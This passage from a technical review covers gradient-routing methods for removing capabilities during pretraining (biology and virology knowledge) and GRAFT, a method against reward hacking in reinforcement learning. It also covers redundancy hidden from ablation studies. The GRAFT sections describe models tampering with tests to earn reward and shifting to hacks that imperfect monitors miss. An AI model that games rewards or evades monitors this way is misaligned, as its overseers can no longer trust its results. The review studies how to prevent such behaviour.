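The second set of experiments is closer to practical use. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier and applied to whole articles, so an article labeled as medicine or geography could still contain biology.

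They compared the method with two filters. The weak filter left out the biology articles, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. To make the losses comparable, they converted each one into a compute penalty, the percentage of training compute that an ordinary model could save and still reach the same loss. On biology, where a high penalty is the goal, Selective Gradient Masking reached 99 percent and the filters 95 and 96 percent. On the rest of the text, a low penalty is better:

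| Method | Related fields | General topics |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% |

The filters have negative penalties on general topics because the researchers filled the freed training time with other articles. The paper reports a 6 percent penalty on general topics for its own method. The penalty is larger in medicine, chemistry and the environment, where the model did much worse than with the weak filter.

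The removal held up well against retraining, as the earlier comparison with RMU showed. Biology performance recovered after 350 training steps in both the model trained with this method and the strictly filtered model, compared with 325 in the weakly filtered model and 50 in the RMU model.

To check whether their model relearned slowly only because it was weaker in general, they repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at about the same loss on general topics. In this comparison, their model took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one. But its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had suppressed some of the knowledge without removing it.

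In principle, one training run yields two models, a complete one for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. But in the version with the strongest removal, even the complete model was bad at biology, with a penalty of 85 percent, because only a small region was allowed to learn from the labeled articles. Shilov and colleagues therefore tried a looser version, which had a larger reserved region and let target text also update the embeddings and some output weights. This lowered the penalty before deletion to 30 percent, while the penalty after deletion was still 88 percent.

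### Auxiliary modules for several domains

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several capabilities that a developer can switch on and off independently. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds one small module per restricted domain to every feedforward layer. The original layer, called the core, is always active.

On text from a restricted domain, the core and the matching module make predictions together. Training on this text always updates the module but only sometimes updates the core. Training on general text always updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core works with or without one.

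In the main experiment, with 800 million parameters, the core learned from about half of the restricted batches. The separation is therefore less strict than in Selective Gradient Masking, where labeled target text never updates the general parameters. The setup resembles the 50 percent label row in the toy calculation, where the target pathway learns from everything and the general pathway learns from half.

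The model trained on 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized or proprietary code. Performance is given as a compute ratio, where 0.5 means the model is as good as an ordinary model halfway through its training.

With complete labels, GRAM performed about as well as filtering on general text and on both the switched-on and switched-off domains. GRAM produced five combinations of capabilities from one training run, while filtering needed a separate run for each. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from a removed domain restored much less of the capability after GRAM than after MaxEnt, a post-training method that pushes a model toward random answers on the target domain.

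On simple stories, a small GRAM model had a compute ratio of 0.95 on retained topics and 0.77 on deleted topics. Filtered models had 0.96 and 0.78. The ratio for deleted topics is this high because most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens, for example, is ordinary language that it can learn from any story. When the researchers increased the number of separate topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total data fixed, the ratio rose somewhat for deleted topics and held steady for retained ones.

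#### Comparison with LoRA

The strongest alternative was LoRA, which freezes a trained model and adds small sets of trainable weights called adapters. Roland and colleagues first trained a model on general text only, then trained one adapter per domain. This worked about as well as GRAM. When the labels are complete, it also gives a simpler guarantee, because the frozen model was never trained on text from the restricted domains.

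GRAM did better than LoRA when several capabilities were on at once. With all four modules active, GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained in that configuration. LoRA got worse in every domain when all four adapters were active. The researchers do not have a clear explanation for the difference. Four modules that combine freely give 16 possible versions of one model.

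GRAM's other advantage appeared when they removed the labels from half of the data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabeled text as general. GRAM trained on it with the core and all modules active, so the right module could learn from the text without being identified. After removal, the compute ratio on the restricted domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both alternatives. This is the best evidence so far that gradient routing works with missing labels at a realistic scale. Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption, but note that they have not tested this explanation directly.

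#### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size, and the larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed domains. Fine-tuning with a fixed amount of text also recovered less in larger models. Roland and colleagues point out in a summary of the work that larger models are still better at the removed domains than smaller ones in absolute terms. The risk of misuse probably depends on this absolute level.

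The result for the largest GRAM model is hard to interpret. Its performance on virology with the module on was far above the trend, which the researchers attribute to their training settings. They marked their guess at the correct value with a dotted line. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, so the upper end of the trend is based on very few runs. Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, has not applied the method to its production models.

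### Separating knowledge by source

The methods so far need labels for each capability, but a related method in *Memorization Sinks* needs only an identifier for each text. Ghosal and colleagues wanted a model to learn from repeated texts without keeping the exact wording. They divide the neurons of each feedforward layer into shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of "sink" neurons. Each text's identifier switches on a fixed random subset of the pool. All active neurons learn, so the method uses no gradient mask. The developer deletes the sink neurons after training.

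Here the sinks gain their lead because other texts interfere with them less. When the model trains on a repeated text, both the shared neurons and the text's sinks learn some of its wording. Before the text appears again, thousands of other texts overwrite what the shared neurons have learned. The sinks keep more of it because they are active for only some of those texts. As the sinks learn to predict the exact wording over many repetitions, the error on it shrinks, leaving the shared neurons little to learn. Patterns that occur in many texts stay in the shared neurons because each occurrence reinforces those patterns there.

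The separation was only partial. Ghosal and colleagues trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text and repeated stories. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorized stories and new ones. In a smaller test, the method still worked when 10 percent of the repetitions carried a wrong identifier, but was much less effective at 50 percent.

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) used this to remove individual sources from models they call NULLs. In their main experiment, each of about six million Wikipedia articles is a source. Every layer has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article's title determines which 100 sinks it uses. Each sink is therefore active for 1.25 percent of the articles, or about 75,000. Two articles share between one and two sinks on average.

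To remove an article from this one-billion-parameter model, the researchers ran the model with the sinks of the most similar other article instead of the article's own. Facts that appeared only in the removed article largely disappeared. Facts that also appeared elsewhere, or that the model could infer from related articles, survived. The result closely matched a model trained without the article. Two post-training methods damaged the related facts roughly as fast as the target facts.

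They also treated the seven Harry Potter books as a single source among 5,000 clusters of web text. With the sinks for the books turned off, retraining on part of the text improved the model's knowledge of the rest no faster than it did in a model that had never seen the books. When a post-training method was used instead, the same knowledge returned within ten steps.

Switching sinks off leaves their weights in the model, so anyone with a copy of the weights could switch them on again. The developer could permanently set those weights to zero, but articles share sinks. Deleting one article's sinks also removes, on average, a little more than one of the 100 sinks per layer assigned to each other article. If sinks are assigned randomly, doing this for about 55 articles would delete half the pool. Permanent deletion is therefore practical for a few sources at most, unless the pool is much larger.

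NULLs also remove sources rather than capabilities. If 50 articles explain how a virus spreads, removing one of them leaves the explanation intact, as intended. A developer who wanted to remove all of virology would have to define it as one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues say that handling requests that do not match a predefined source is an open problem.

### Where these methods may fail

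In most of the tests with missing labels, the researchers removed labels at random, but real classifiers make systematic errors. A classifier trained on textbooks might recognize nearly every formal virology paper and miss most forum posts about laboratory technique. Absorption could still work if both kinds of text rely on the same features. If the forum posts contain knowledge that never appears in labeled text, the target region has no advantage in learning it, and the general parameters are just as likely to learn it. The 20 virology tokens and the Wikipedia labels are some evidence that narrow or imperfect labels can be enough. Neither experiment varied which kinds of text went unlabeled, and Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as a question for future research.

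Filtering may also be less fragile than these comparisons suggest. *DETER* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering individual tokens, instead of whole documents, became more effective with scale and tolerated label errors given enough pretraining compute. Neither Shilov and colleagues nor Roland and colleagues compared their methods with token-level filtering.

Gradient routing also has to begin early, because it controls where new knowledge goes but doesn't affect knowledge that is already in place. When *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* applied the masking rule alone to a model that had finished pretraining, the model still scored 68.4 percent on the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge after the target experts were removed. Nobody has yet shown that the separation in a GRAM or NULLs model survives the fine-tuning that turns a language model into an assistant.

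Every method of this kind is limited by the knowledge that dangerous and useful capabilities share. Much of what a person needs to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. If the general parameters store that biology, the model may be able to work out part of what the developer deleted. If the target region stores it, deleting the region also makes the model worse at medicine and chemistry, as the 38 percent penalty in the Wikipedia model shows. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can offer a better compromise than filtering, but they don't expect it to avoid the conflict.

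Finally, a user can put the missing information into the prompt. A model without virology in its parameters can still read a virology paper and reason about it with its general abilities. Models trained on filtered data have this weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect theirs to have it too. They see removal as one layer of defence among several.

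## Gradient routing in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers train a language model further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and an update makes high-reward attempts more likely. A developer who routes gradients at this stage usually wants to remove a bad habit rather than a body of knowledge. The developer cannot label the data in advance, because the model produces it during training.

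### A second feedback loop

In pretraining, a part of the network that has learned more than the others can receive more of the learning signal, but this does not change the training texts. Reinforcement learning adds a second feedback loop because the model trains on its own outputs. It produces rewarded behaviour more often, and so trains on that behaviour more often.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* expresses this loop as an equation. Each possible behaviour $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $\pi_i$. If behaviour $i$ earns $r_i$ on average and all behaviours together average $\bar r$, the score changes at the rate

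$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

The bracketed term is the behaviour's advantage, meaning how much better it does than average. The factor $\pi_i$ appears because training can reinforce a behaviour only when the model tries it.

Two behaviours that earn the same reward have the same advantage, so the more likely one gets the larger update. Geodesic prove that when both earn the highest reward available, the ratio of their probabilities keeps growing as long as some worse behaviour remains. By the test from the urn models, this feedback leads to a takeover.

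Geodesic also consider a model that can solve 80 percent of its tasks honestly but has a shortcut that always earns full reward. The table applies the equation to this case with made-up probabilities. Attempts that neither solve the task honestly nor use the shortcut fail and earn nothing.

| Honest attempts | Shortcuts | Average reward | Change in honest score | Change in shortcut score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
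| 5% | 5% | 0.09 | +0.036 | +0.046 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.10 | +0.070 | +0.018 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.81 | −0.010 | +0.010 |

If the shortcut and honest work start out equally likely, the shortcut becomes more common. If the shortcut starts out rare, training favors honest work at first. But once nearly all attempts are honest, honest work receives slightly less reward than the average, and the shortcut starts to replace it. In this model, making the shortcut rare at the start only delays it, though the delay may last longer than the training run.

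*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a common training objective that rewards correct answers and penalizes drifting from the original model. If training included every correct answer, each would gain in proportion to its original probability. Two correct answers with probabilities of 10 and 1 percent might rise to 50 and 5 percent, keeping the same ratio. But training only uses the answers that the model produces. In 32 attempts, the model would have a 97 percent chance of producing the first answer at least once, but only a 28 percent chance of producing the second. A correct answer that the model never produces gets no reinforcement, much like an expert that receives no tokens.

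These are mathematical models, and Geodesic caution that theirs doesn't prove anything about language models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common and tests it on several training pipelines.

### Reward hacking and imperfect monitors

The shortcut in the table is an example of reward hacking, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines as taking actions that lead to high reward but that the designers did not intend. A model can do this without having any concept of reward. Meinke distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, where the model actively reasons about what would earn reward.

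People can't check every attempt for hacks. The training run described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, produced more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. Developers therefore use automatic monitors, which make mistakes. If developers take reward away from flagged attempts, a hack that the monitor misses keeps its full advantage, and the second loop amplifies it. Filtering out flagged attempts has the same weakness.

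### How GRAFT works

In October 2026, Ward and colleagues published GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), which does not change the reward and uses the monitor only to decide which parameters each attempt updates. They freeze the original model and add two small, equally sized groups of neurons, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to every feedforward layer. The forget adapter is meant to be deleted before release, leaving the retain adapter in the model.

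| Attempt | Adapters switched on | Adapters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | Both | Both |
| Flagged | Both | Forget only, at double strength |
| Anchor training | Retain only | Retain only |

Anchor training runs alongside the rest of training, ideally in a similar environment that has no loopholes. It trains the model in the configuration the developer will release, so that the retain adapter learns to work without the forget adapter.

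The doubling keeps the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty. An unflagged attempt updates two adapters and a flagged one updates only one, so without the doubling the model would learn flagged behaviour more slowly, and undetected hacks would again have an advantage.

GRAFT also changes the baseline for judging each attempt. GRPO, the method it builds on, samples a group of attempts at the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose two flagged hacks and one honest solution earn 1 each, and a failed attempt earns 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest solution counts as +0.25 and the failure as −0.75, leaving aside a scaling factor. Since the retain adapter learns only from those two attempts, it would mostly learn what to avoid. GRAFT averages over only the unflagged attempts, so the two count as +0.5 and −0.5.

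Cloud and colleagues had already tried gradient routing in reinforcement learning, but only with a tiny network in a five-by-five grid world. *Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight* later found that a simple baseline with early stopping did about as well there, so GRAFT needed stronger comparisons.

### An arithmetic task with loopholes

The main experiment uses Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returns both its solution and the program that tests the solution. It gets full reward if the two agree, so it can also earn that reward by tampering with what it returns. The monitor detects only the crudest kind of tampering. A preliminary training phase had brought the hack rate to 4.7 percent to ensure that the model would discover hacks during reinforcement learning.

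With no countermeasure, the model hacked on most attempts. With a penalty for flagged attempts, it stopped using the detectable hack but used an undetected kind about 26 percent of the time, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that it didn't hack at all. The size of the penalty made little difference.

With GRAFT, the complete model used the detectable hack on up to 38 percent of attempts. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, the rate for hacks of all kinds combined was 1.6 percent. On a version of the task without loopholes, the released model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the model they started from.

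The most informative comparison is with GRAFT without routing, where both adapters learn from every attempt and the researchers still delete one at the end. This version did the task equally well but hacked about 22 percent of the time. Since both versions included anchor training and the deletion of half the newly trained parameters, neither explains the result.

GRAFT's lead is smaller in a variant where only half of the prompts have loopholes. Inoculation prompting worked just as well in that variant. Inoculation prompting adds a prompt during training that asks for or permits the bad behaviour, then removes the prompt afterwards.

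The forget adapter also learned something broader than the one detectable hack. In another coding environment, the complete model hacked about 40 percent of the time, compared with 11.5 percent for the original model, and mostly in a way that had been impossible during training. Deleting the adapter reduced the rate to 9.9 percent. The remaining hacks probably reflect the original model's tendency to hack, which is stored in frozen weights that the deletion doesn't change.

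### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, in six toy environments. In one, the model answers simple questions about household objects and earns a small bonus for using certain filler words, only some of which the monitor recognizes. Penalties and filtering both produced models that hacked almost only in ways the monitor didn't detect. In the released configuration, models trained with GRAFT hacked less than those trained with any other method they tested. They still performed better on the task than the original model, though often worse than models trained with reward penalties.

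The monitor was not fully separate from the reward in these runs. The researchers had no suitable second environment, so they did the anchor training in the same one and took reward away from flagged attempts. Anchor attempts made up 128 of every 640 attempts, so the monitor affected the reward for a fifth of the training. In a separate test, they used only prompts without loopholes for anchor training. Hacking again fell to zero, even with 16 ordinary attempts for each anchor attempt, but the model's skill at the task may have come from the anchor attempts.

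They also weakened the monitor so that it flagged only half, a quarter or a tenth of the hacks it could recognize. At every level, GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty with the same monitor. In several environments, it reduced hacking considerably even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of these hacks.

It is still unknown how often penalties backfire in practice. The researchers deliberately chose environments where penalties backfire, and all the monitors followed simple rules. A language model used as a monitor might make different errors.

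### Learning from recorded attempts

In the largest experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded attempts at programming tasks, without reinforcement learning. Half of the recordings contained reward hacking, and a fifth of those were labeled as such. The labeled recordings updated only the forget adapter, while nearly all the others updated both the forget and retain adapters. About 44 percent of the unlabeled recordings contained hacking that the retain adapter could learn.

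The models then attempted 99 new tasks with an instruction to look for shortcuts. The GRAFT model never hacked. The original model hacked on roughly 30 percent of the tasks, as did a model trained only on honest recordings. Without routing, the rate was about 80 percent. The GRAFT model solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data.

Without the instruction, routing made no clear difference. With nearly every method, the trained model hacked on fewer than about 5 percent of tasks, and the model trained without routing solved more tasks honestly than the one trained with GRAFT. Each method had only one training run, and zero hacks in 99 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. As in most of the pretraining experiments, labels were missing at random, which is easier to handle than labels missing systematically.

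### Why undetected hacks disappear too

Ward and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the retain adapter mostly doesn't learn to hack, even though it trains on every hack that the monitor misses.

#### Preempted exploration

If the model already earns full reward through a detectable hack, it has little to gain from other hacks. If honest attempts succeed 60 percent of the time and every hack earns 1, an undetected hack has an advantage of 0.4 in a model that makes only honest attempts. Once nine in ten attempts are detectable hacks, the average reward is 0.96 and the advantage is only 0.04. GRAFT's modified average changes these numbers for individual attempts, but on average hardly changes what the complete model learns. A penalty on the detectable hack increases the advantage of other hacks, because it removes the hack that was keeping the average reward high.

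#### Inoculation

The model makes its attempts with both adapters on. If the forget adapter already makes a hack likely, the model learns less from that hack. In training on recorded text, the gradient on a word's score is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives that word. If the forget adapter raises this probability from 10 to 90 percent, the gradient falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for both adapters.

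#### Absorption

The forget adapter may also receive a larger share of any remaining training pressure toward hacks. As in pretraining, features that already help produce hacks would become stronger, and the retain adapter would not need to develop its own.

| Result | Preempted exploration | Inoculation | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B never takes up the undetected kinds of hack | Explains it | Not needed | Not needed |
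| Some small models keep producing undetected hacks, but the released versions rarely hack | Can't explain it | Possible | Possible |
| Qwen3-32B learns from fixed recordings and still doesn't hack | Can't explain it | Probably only part of it | Possible |

The inoculation entry in the last row comes from a comparison with a fixed "inoculation adapter". The researchers trained a forget adapter only on the labeled hacks, froze it, and then trained the retain adapter on everything else. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* reports that adapters of this kind suppress unwanted traits better than prompts do. In the Qwen3-32B experiment, GRAFT outperformed the fixed adapter, so training both adapters together seems to matter, though this again comes from a single run of each method.

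The evidence for absorption is also weak. The main measurement supporting it is the strong separation of gradient norms that Shilov and colleagues saw in pretraining, which has so far not carried over to fine-tuning. Ward and colleagues looked for it in toy environments and did not find it, though their runs were exploratory and they did not publish the measurements. Absorption could still work through the direction of the gradients.

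A comparison of adapter designs offers indirect support. The researchers also tried LoRA adapters, whose contributions add up within the same weight matrix, and these separated the behaviours less well. If each adapter were a full matrix added to the original, both would get exactly the same gradient from every unflagged attempt. This matches the equation for competing pathways, where the exponent is zero with one layer, so the pathway that is ahead grows no faster than the other. GRAFT's own adapters multiply three matrices, which allows a lead to grow. Absorption needs such feedback, but the difference between the two designs could have other causes.

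### Starting absorption without labels

If absorption requires only a lead, a developer might be able to supply one through the starting weights instead of using a monitor. A 2026 blog post, which Ward and colleagues cite as concurrent work, describes an attempt to do this with Qwen3-4B on a coding benchmark that has a loophole.

The author first tried to flag hacks automatically using a direction computed as the average difference between the model's hidden states for hacking and honest solutions. This seemed to work, but so did a direction computed from texts about vampires and werewolves. To save time, the author had added ready-made hacks to the training data, while the honest solutions came from the model itself, so almost any direction could separate the two sources. After the author fixed this flaw, none of the directions identified hacks reliably.

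In the next experiment, which no longer had the flaw, nothing was flagged. The author set the starting weights of two adapters using opposite signs of the difference between hacking and honest solutions, then trained both on every attempt. The trained model's hack rate was 0.529. Removing the adapter that started on the hacking side reduced it to 0.195, a drop of 63 percent.

The author considers this a partial success, but the control experiment casts doubt on that. The control reversed the signs, so the removed adapter had started on the honest side, yet the hack rate after removal was still only 0.22. The model solved 15 percent of the problems, compared with 17 percent in the main run. Each evaluation used 32 prompts, so the difference in hack rates amounts to less than one prompt. Much of the drop may come from removing half of what the model had learned, regardless of which half.

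### How GRAFT can fail

Deleting the forget adapter can also remove useful skills. Unflagged attempts, which include the honest successes, update both adapters, so part of the skill can end up in the one the developer deletes. The reward doesn't favour storing it in either adapter. In four variants of the coding tests whose prompts looked less like the training prompts, the complete model hacked about as rarely as the original, so there was little hacking to remove, but deleting the forget adapter still lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

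Anchor training is the main protection against this loss. Without it, task performance fell to nearly zero in two of the six toy environments and below the original model's level in another. Leaving it out made no significant difference on the arithmetic task, however. Developers may struggle to find a realistic anchor environment without loopholes.

GRAFT can't teach a behaviour that the model never tries. In a harder version of a toy sorting task, the model could not tell which prompts had the loophole, so it tried the hack on all of them. With no honest attempts to reinforce, the retain adapter had nothing useful to learn from the task. In the equation, $\pi_i$ for honest work was close to zero, so it could not grow however large the advantage. A reward penalty did slightly better here because it lowered the reward for detectable hacks, which left some room for honest attempts.

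The method also depends on detected and undetected hacks having enough in common. In a toy environment about addition, Ward and colleagues swapped which forms of hacking the monitor could recognize, and the released model then hacked about 60 percent of the time. The swap probably hid most of the early hacks from the monitor, but that can't fully explain the result, because GRAFT still worked in the environment with household objects, where the monitor missed four fifths of the early hacks. A developer would therefore have difficulty predicting before training whether a given blind spot is harmless, and the same monitor could not reveal the remaining hacks afterwards.

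Developers can combine routing with penalties, for example by using one monitor to adjust the reward and another to route gradients. That would keep some pressure toward honest attempts in cases like the sorting task, but it would again reward hacks that the first monitor misses.

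## Duplicated capabilities that ablation does not reveal

If a model still performs a task after losing a forget adapter or an expert, another part may be doing the same job. This hidden redundancy can lead researchers to conclude that a vital part is useless or that the model has lost a capability it still has.

### Two copies of one skill

Suppose a model has to choose between two answers, and parts A and B each add 6 to the right answer's score. If the right answer's score exceeds the wrong answer's by $s$, the model chooses correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

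| Parts switched on | Lead | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | 99.999% |
| A only | 6 | 99.75% |
| B only | 6 | 99.75% |
| Neither | 0 | 50% |

Ablating either A or B alone lowers accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point, so someone who tested one part at a time would conclude that the model needs neither. Ablating both lowers accuracy to chance.

In this case, measuring the lead reveals the copies, because it falls from 12 to 6 when either part is missing. A dormant backup is harder to find. If B adds nothing while A works and adds 6 only when A's contribution is missing, the lead is 6 with both parts, 6 without A and 6 without B. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in any test that examines one part at a time in the intact model.

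Ablating parts together reveals duplicated capabilities, but there are many combinations to test. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They form 10,296 pairs and almost half a million triples. Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work by first removing the heads already known to do the task. They then ablate each remaining head and measure how much larger the effect is than in the intact model.

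Training can produce two full copies of a capability, in parts A and B, only if B still receives a learning signal after A succeeds. B receives very little when the two always run together. Once A alone brings the probability of the correct answer to 99.75 percent, the gradient on the score is 0.0025, down from 0.5 at the start, so a lead for A works against duplication. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts during training, strengthens B's signal. If it switches A off on a tenth of the examples, B's average signal is about 20 times as large. If A and B are experts and only one runs per token, A's skill never reduces B's error, so a balancing rule that splits similar tokens between them can train two complete copies.

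### Backup heads and self-repair

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes backup attention heads in GPT-2 small. The model's task is to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. A few "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output. If researchers ablate these heads, other heads that don't normally copy the name start to do so.

Gong and colleagues measured how well these backups work. In the intact model, the right name scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing three name movers lowers the difference only to 2.29, because eight backup heads raise their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

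The conditional test ranked a backup above an ordinary head about 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. It did no better than chance when the researchers first removed three other heads instead of the name movers, even though this caused similar damage. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular name movers rather than to damage in general.

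McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model recalling facts. When they replaced the output of a whole attention layer in the middle of the network, the most likely word's score fell, but later layers restored about 70 percent of the loss. Some of the recovery came from another attention layer, which contributed more. The rest came from late feedforward layers, which normally lower that score and now lowered it less.

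Compensation for single heads is less regular. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested it on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. They define self-repair as a head's direct contribution to the correct word's score minus the drop in that score when the head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and ablation sometimes raised the score.

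Researchers suspected early on that dropout caused self-repair, since it trains a network to work with missing parts. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2. They speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that can work without them. None of these studies tested whether rich-get-richer dynamics play a role.

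### Backups, counterweights and rescaling

Some self-repair is a side effect of normalization. Before computing the final scores, a language model divides its hidden state by the state's size. Ablating a head often makes the state smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. Suppose the right word has a score of 15, a head contributes 0.5 points of that score, and the ablation scales up the rest by 2 percent. The new score is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. The difference of 0.29 is measured as self-repair, although no other part of the model has taken over the head's function.

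Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30 percent of self-repair. Rescaling matters less for the GPT-2 backups, which kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance when Gong and colleagues held the normalization fixed.

Another side effect comes from parts that always push against a signal. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four language models whether statements were true. In each model, they gradually weakened the signal from one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict. Of the 81 downstream parts they tested, 68 changed roughly in a straight line as the signal weakened, whereas a part that switches on only when those neurons fail would stay flat and then jump. Of those 68, 52 moved against the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 parts counterweights and argue that ablation releases opposition that was already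 there.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters for removal. Part A contributes 6 in both rows:

| Other part | Lead in the intact model | Lead without A | Measured self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counterweight that subtracts half of what A adds | 6 − 3 = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A backup that adds 3 when A is missing | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Both models show the same measured self-repair, but the first has lost the skill and the second has kept half of it. A developer who wants to remove a skill should therefore measure how much of the skill remains, not how much of A's contribution the model appears to recover.

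By that standard, GPT-2's backup is real, since the model keeps 89 percent of its lead. Ahmad and colleagues interpret the case differently. Seven of the ten heads they could test there followed a straight line, and all seven met their definition of a counterweight. But that definition requires only that a part's contribution rise as the signal weakens, so a backup that takes over gradually would also meet it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports both mechanisms in this task. Two heads that normally push against the predicted name account for 39 percent of the self-repair, while the backup heads work differently.

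Layers often oppose each other even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers partly reverse the contribution of the layer just before them in five of seven model families. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5 percent of pretraining and had begun to appear after 21 percent, so the model learns it. The pattern was missing in GPT-2 and Phi, perhaps because those models use dropout. If so, dropout discourages this source of apparent repair.

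### Models that adapt to a random router

*Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, March 2026) describes how a model can adapt to almost any router during training, so that the router's choices hardly matter. The paper calls this "routing absorption", but "co-adaptation" is a clearer name. It differs from absorption in gradient routing, where a chosen region also learns from related unlabeled data.

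The main experiment uses a transformer with 31 million parameters and small gates that control how strongly each token attends to each earlier one. The gates were either trained along with the model or fixed at random values. After 50,000 steps, perplexity was 48.73 with trained gates and 49.83 with random ones. A model without gates reached 37.32, so training the gates closed only about 9 percent of the gap between the random-gate model and the one without gates.

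The gates made a large difference when the rest of the model was frozen and could not adapt. Learned gates reached 37.29 and random gates 46.86. But keeping only the 64 best positions for each token gives 46.00, so the learned gates probably reached 37.29 by letting nearly everything through, and the result doesn't show that they were selective in a useful way.

Aquino-Michaels then added gates to Qwen3-1.7B, a larger pretrained model, and varied how many of its 28 attention layers could adapt:

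| Layers free to adapt | Perplexity, learned gates | Perplexity, random gates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.71 | 42.26 |
| 2 | 10.13 | 23.07 |
| 4 | 10.03 | 21.04 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 17.40 |

Nearly all of the narrowing comes from the random gates, as one would expect if the model compensates for them. In a separate test that gated a single layer and left it free to adapt, both versions reached 8.80.

A model that has adapted to its gates can also depend on them, like the modules that failed when run alone. Aquino-Michaels replaced the small model's soft gates with masks that keep 64 positions and drop the rest. Perplexity rose to 602, compared with 49 for a model trained without gates, even though the masks selected the right positions about equally well in both.

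The experiments used attention gates, so they don't show that co-adaptation creates duplicate experts. Aquino-Michaels cites earlier work by Roller and colleagues in which a fixed hash-based router did as well as a learned one in a mixture of experts. Purely random routing, as in the coin-toss example, would give every expert the same skills. This duplication would come from shared training under a router that doesn't separate the inputs, and it wouldn't require any expert to have an early lead. A developer could check for this by training a second model with a random, frozen router. If the second model performs about as well, the learned router's choices are weak evidence that the experts have separate skills.

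### Experts with overlapping inputs

Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, measured how much the experts in six mixture-of-experts models overlap. For each expert, they found the 128 directions that best describe the variation in the hidden states routed to it. They divided the average distance between two experts' sets of directions by the typical variation within one expert's inputs. A value well above 1 would mean the experts handle clearly separate kinds of input.

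Across 18 layers, the values ranged from 0.78 to 1.06, with a median of 0.97, so two experts differ about as much as neighbourhoods within a single expert's inputs do. This result doesn't fit the view that experts are separate skills, each with its own region of inputs.

However, the experts are not interchangeable. The directions of other experts with similar loads typically left 28 percent more of a token unexplained than the directions of the experts the router chose.

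Tian and colleagues tested whether the overlapping experts were redundant by starting with the highest-ranked expert for each token and adding the others one at a time. Prediction improved in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive. In OLMoE's last layer, the first addition lowered the loss by 0.091 and the last by only 0.003. The lower-ranked experts still mattered as a group, since replacing all seven in that layer did more damage than replacing the top one.

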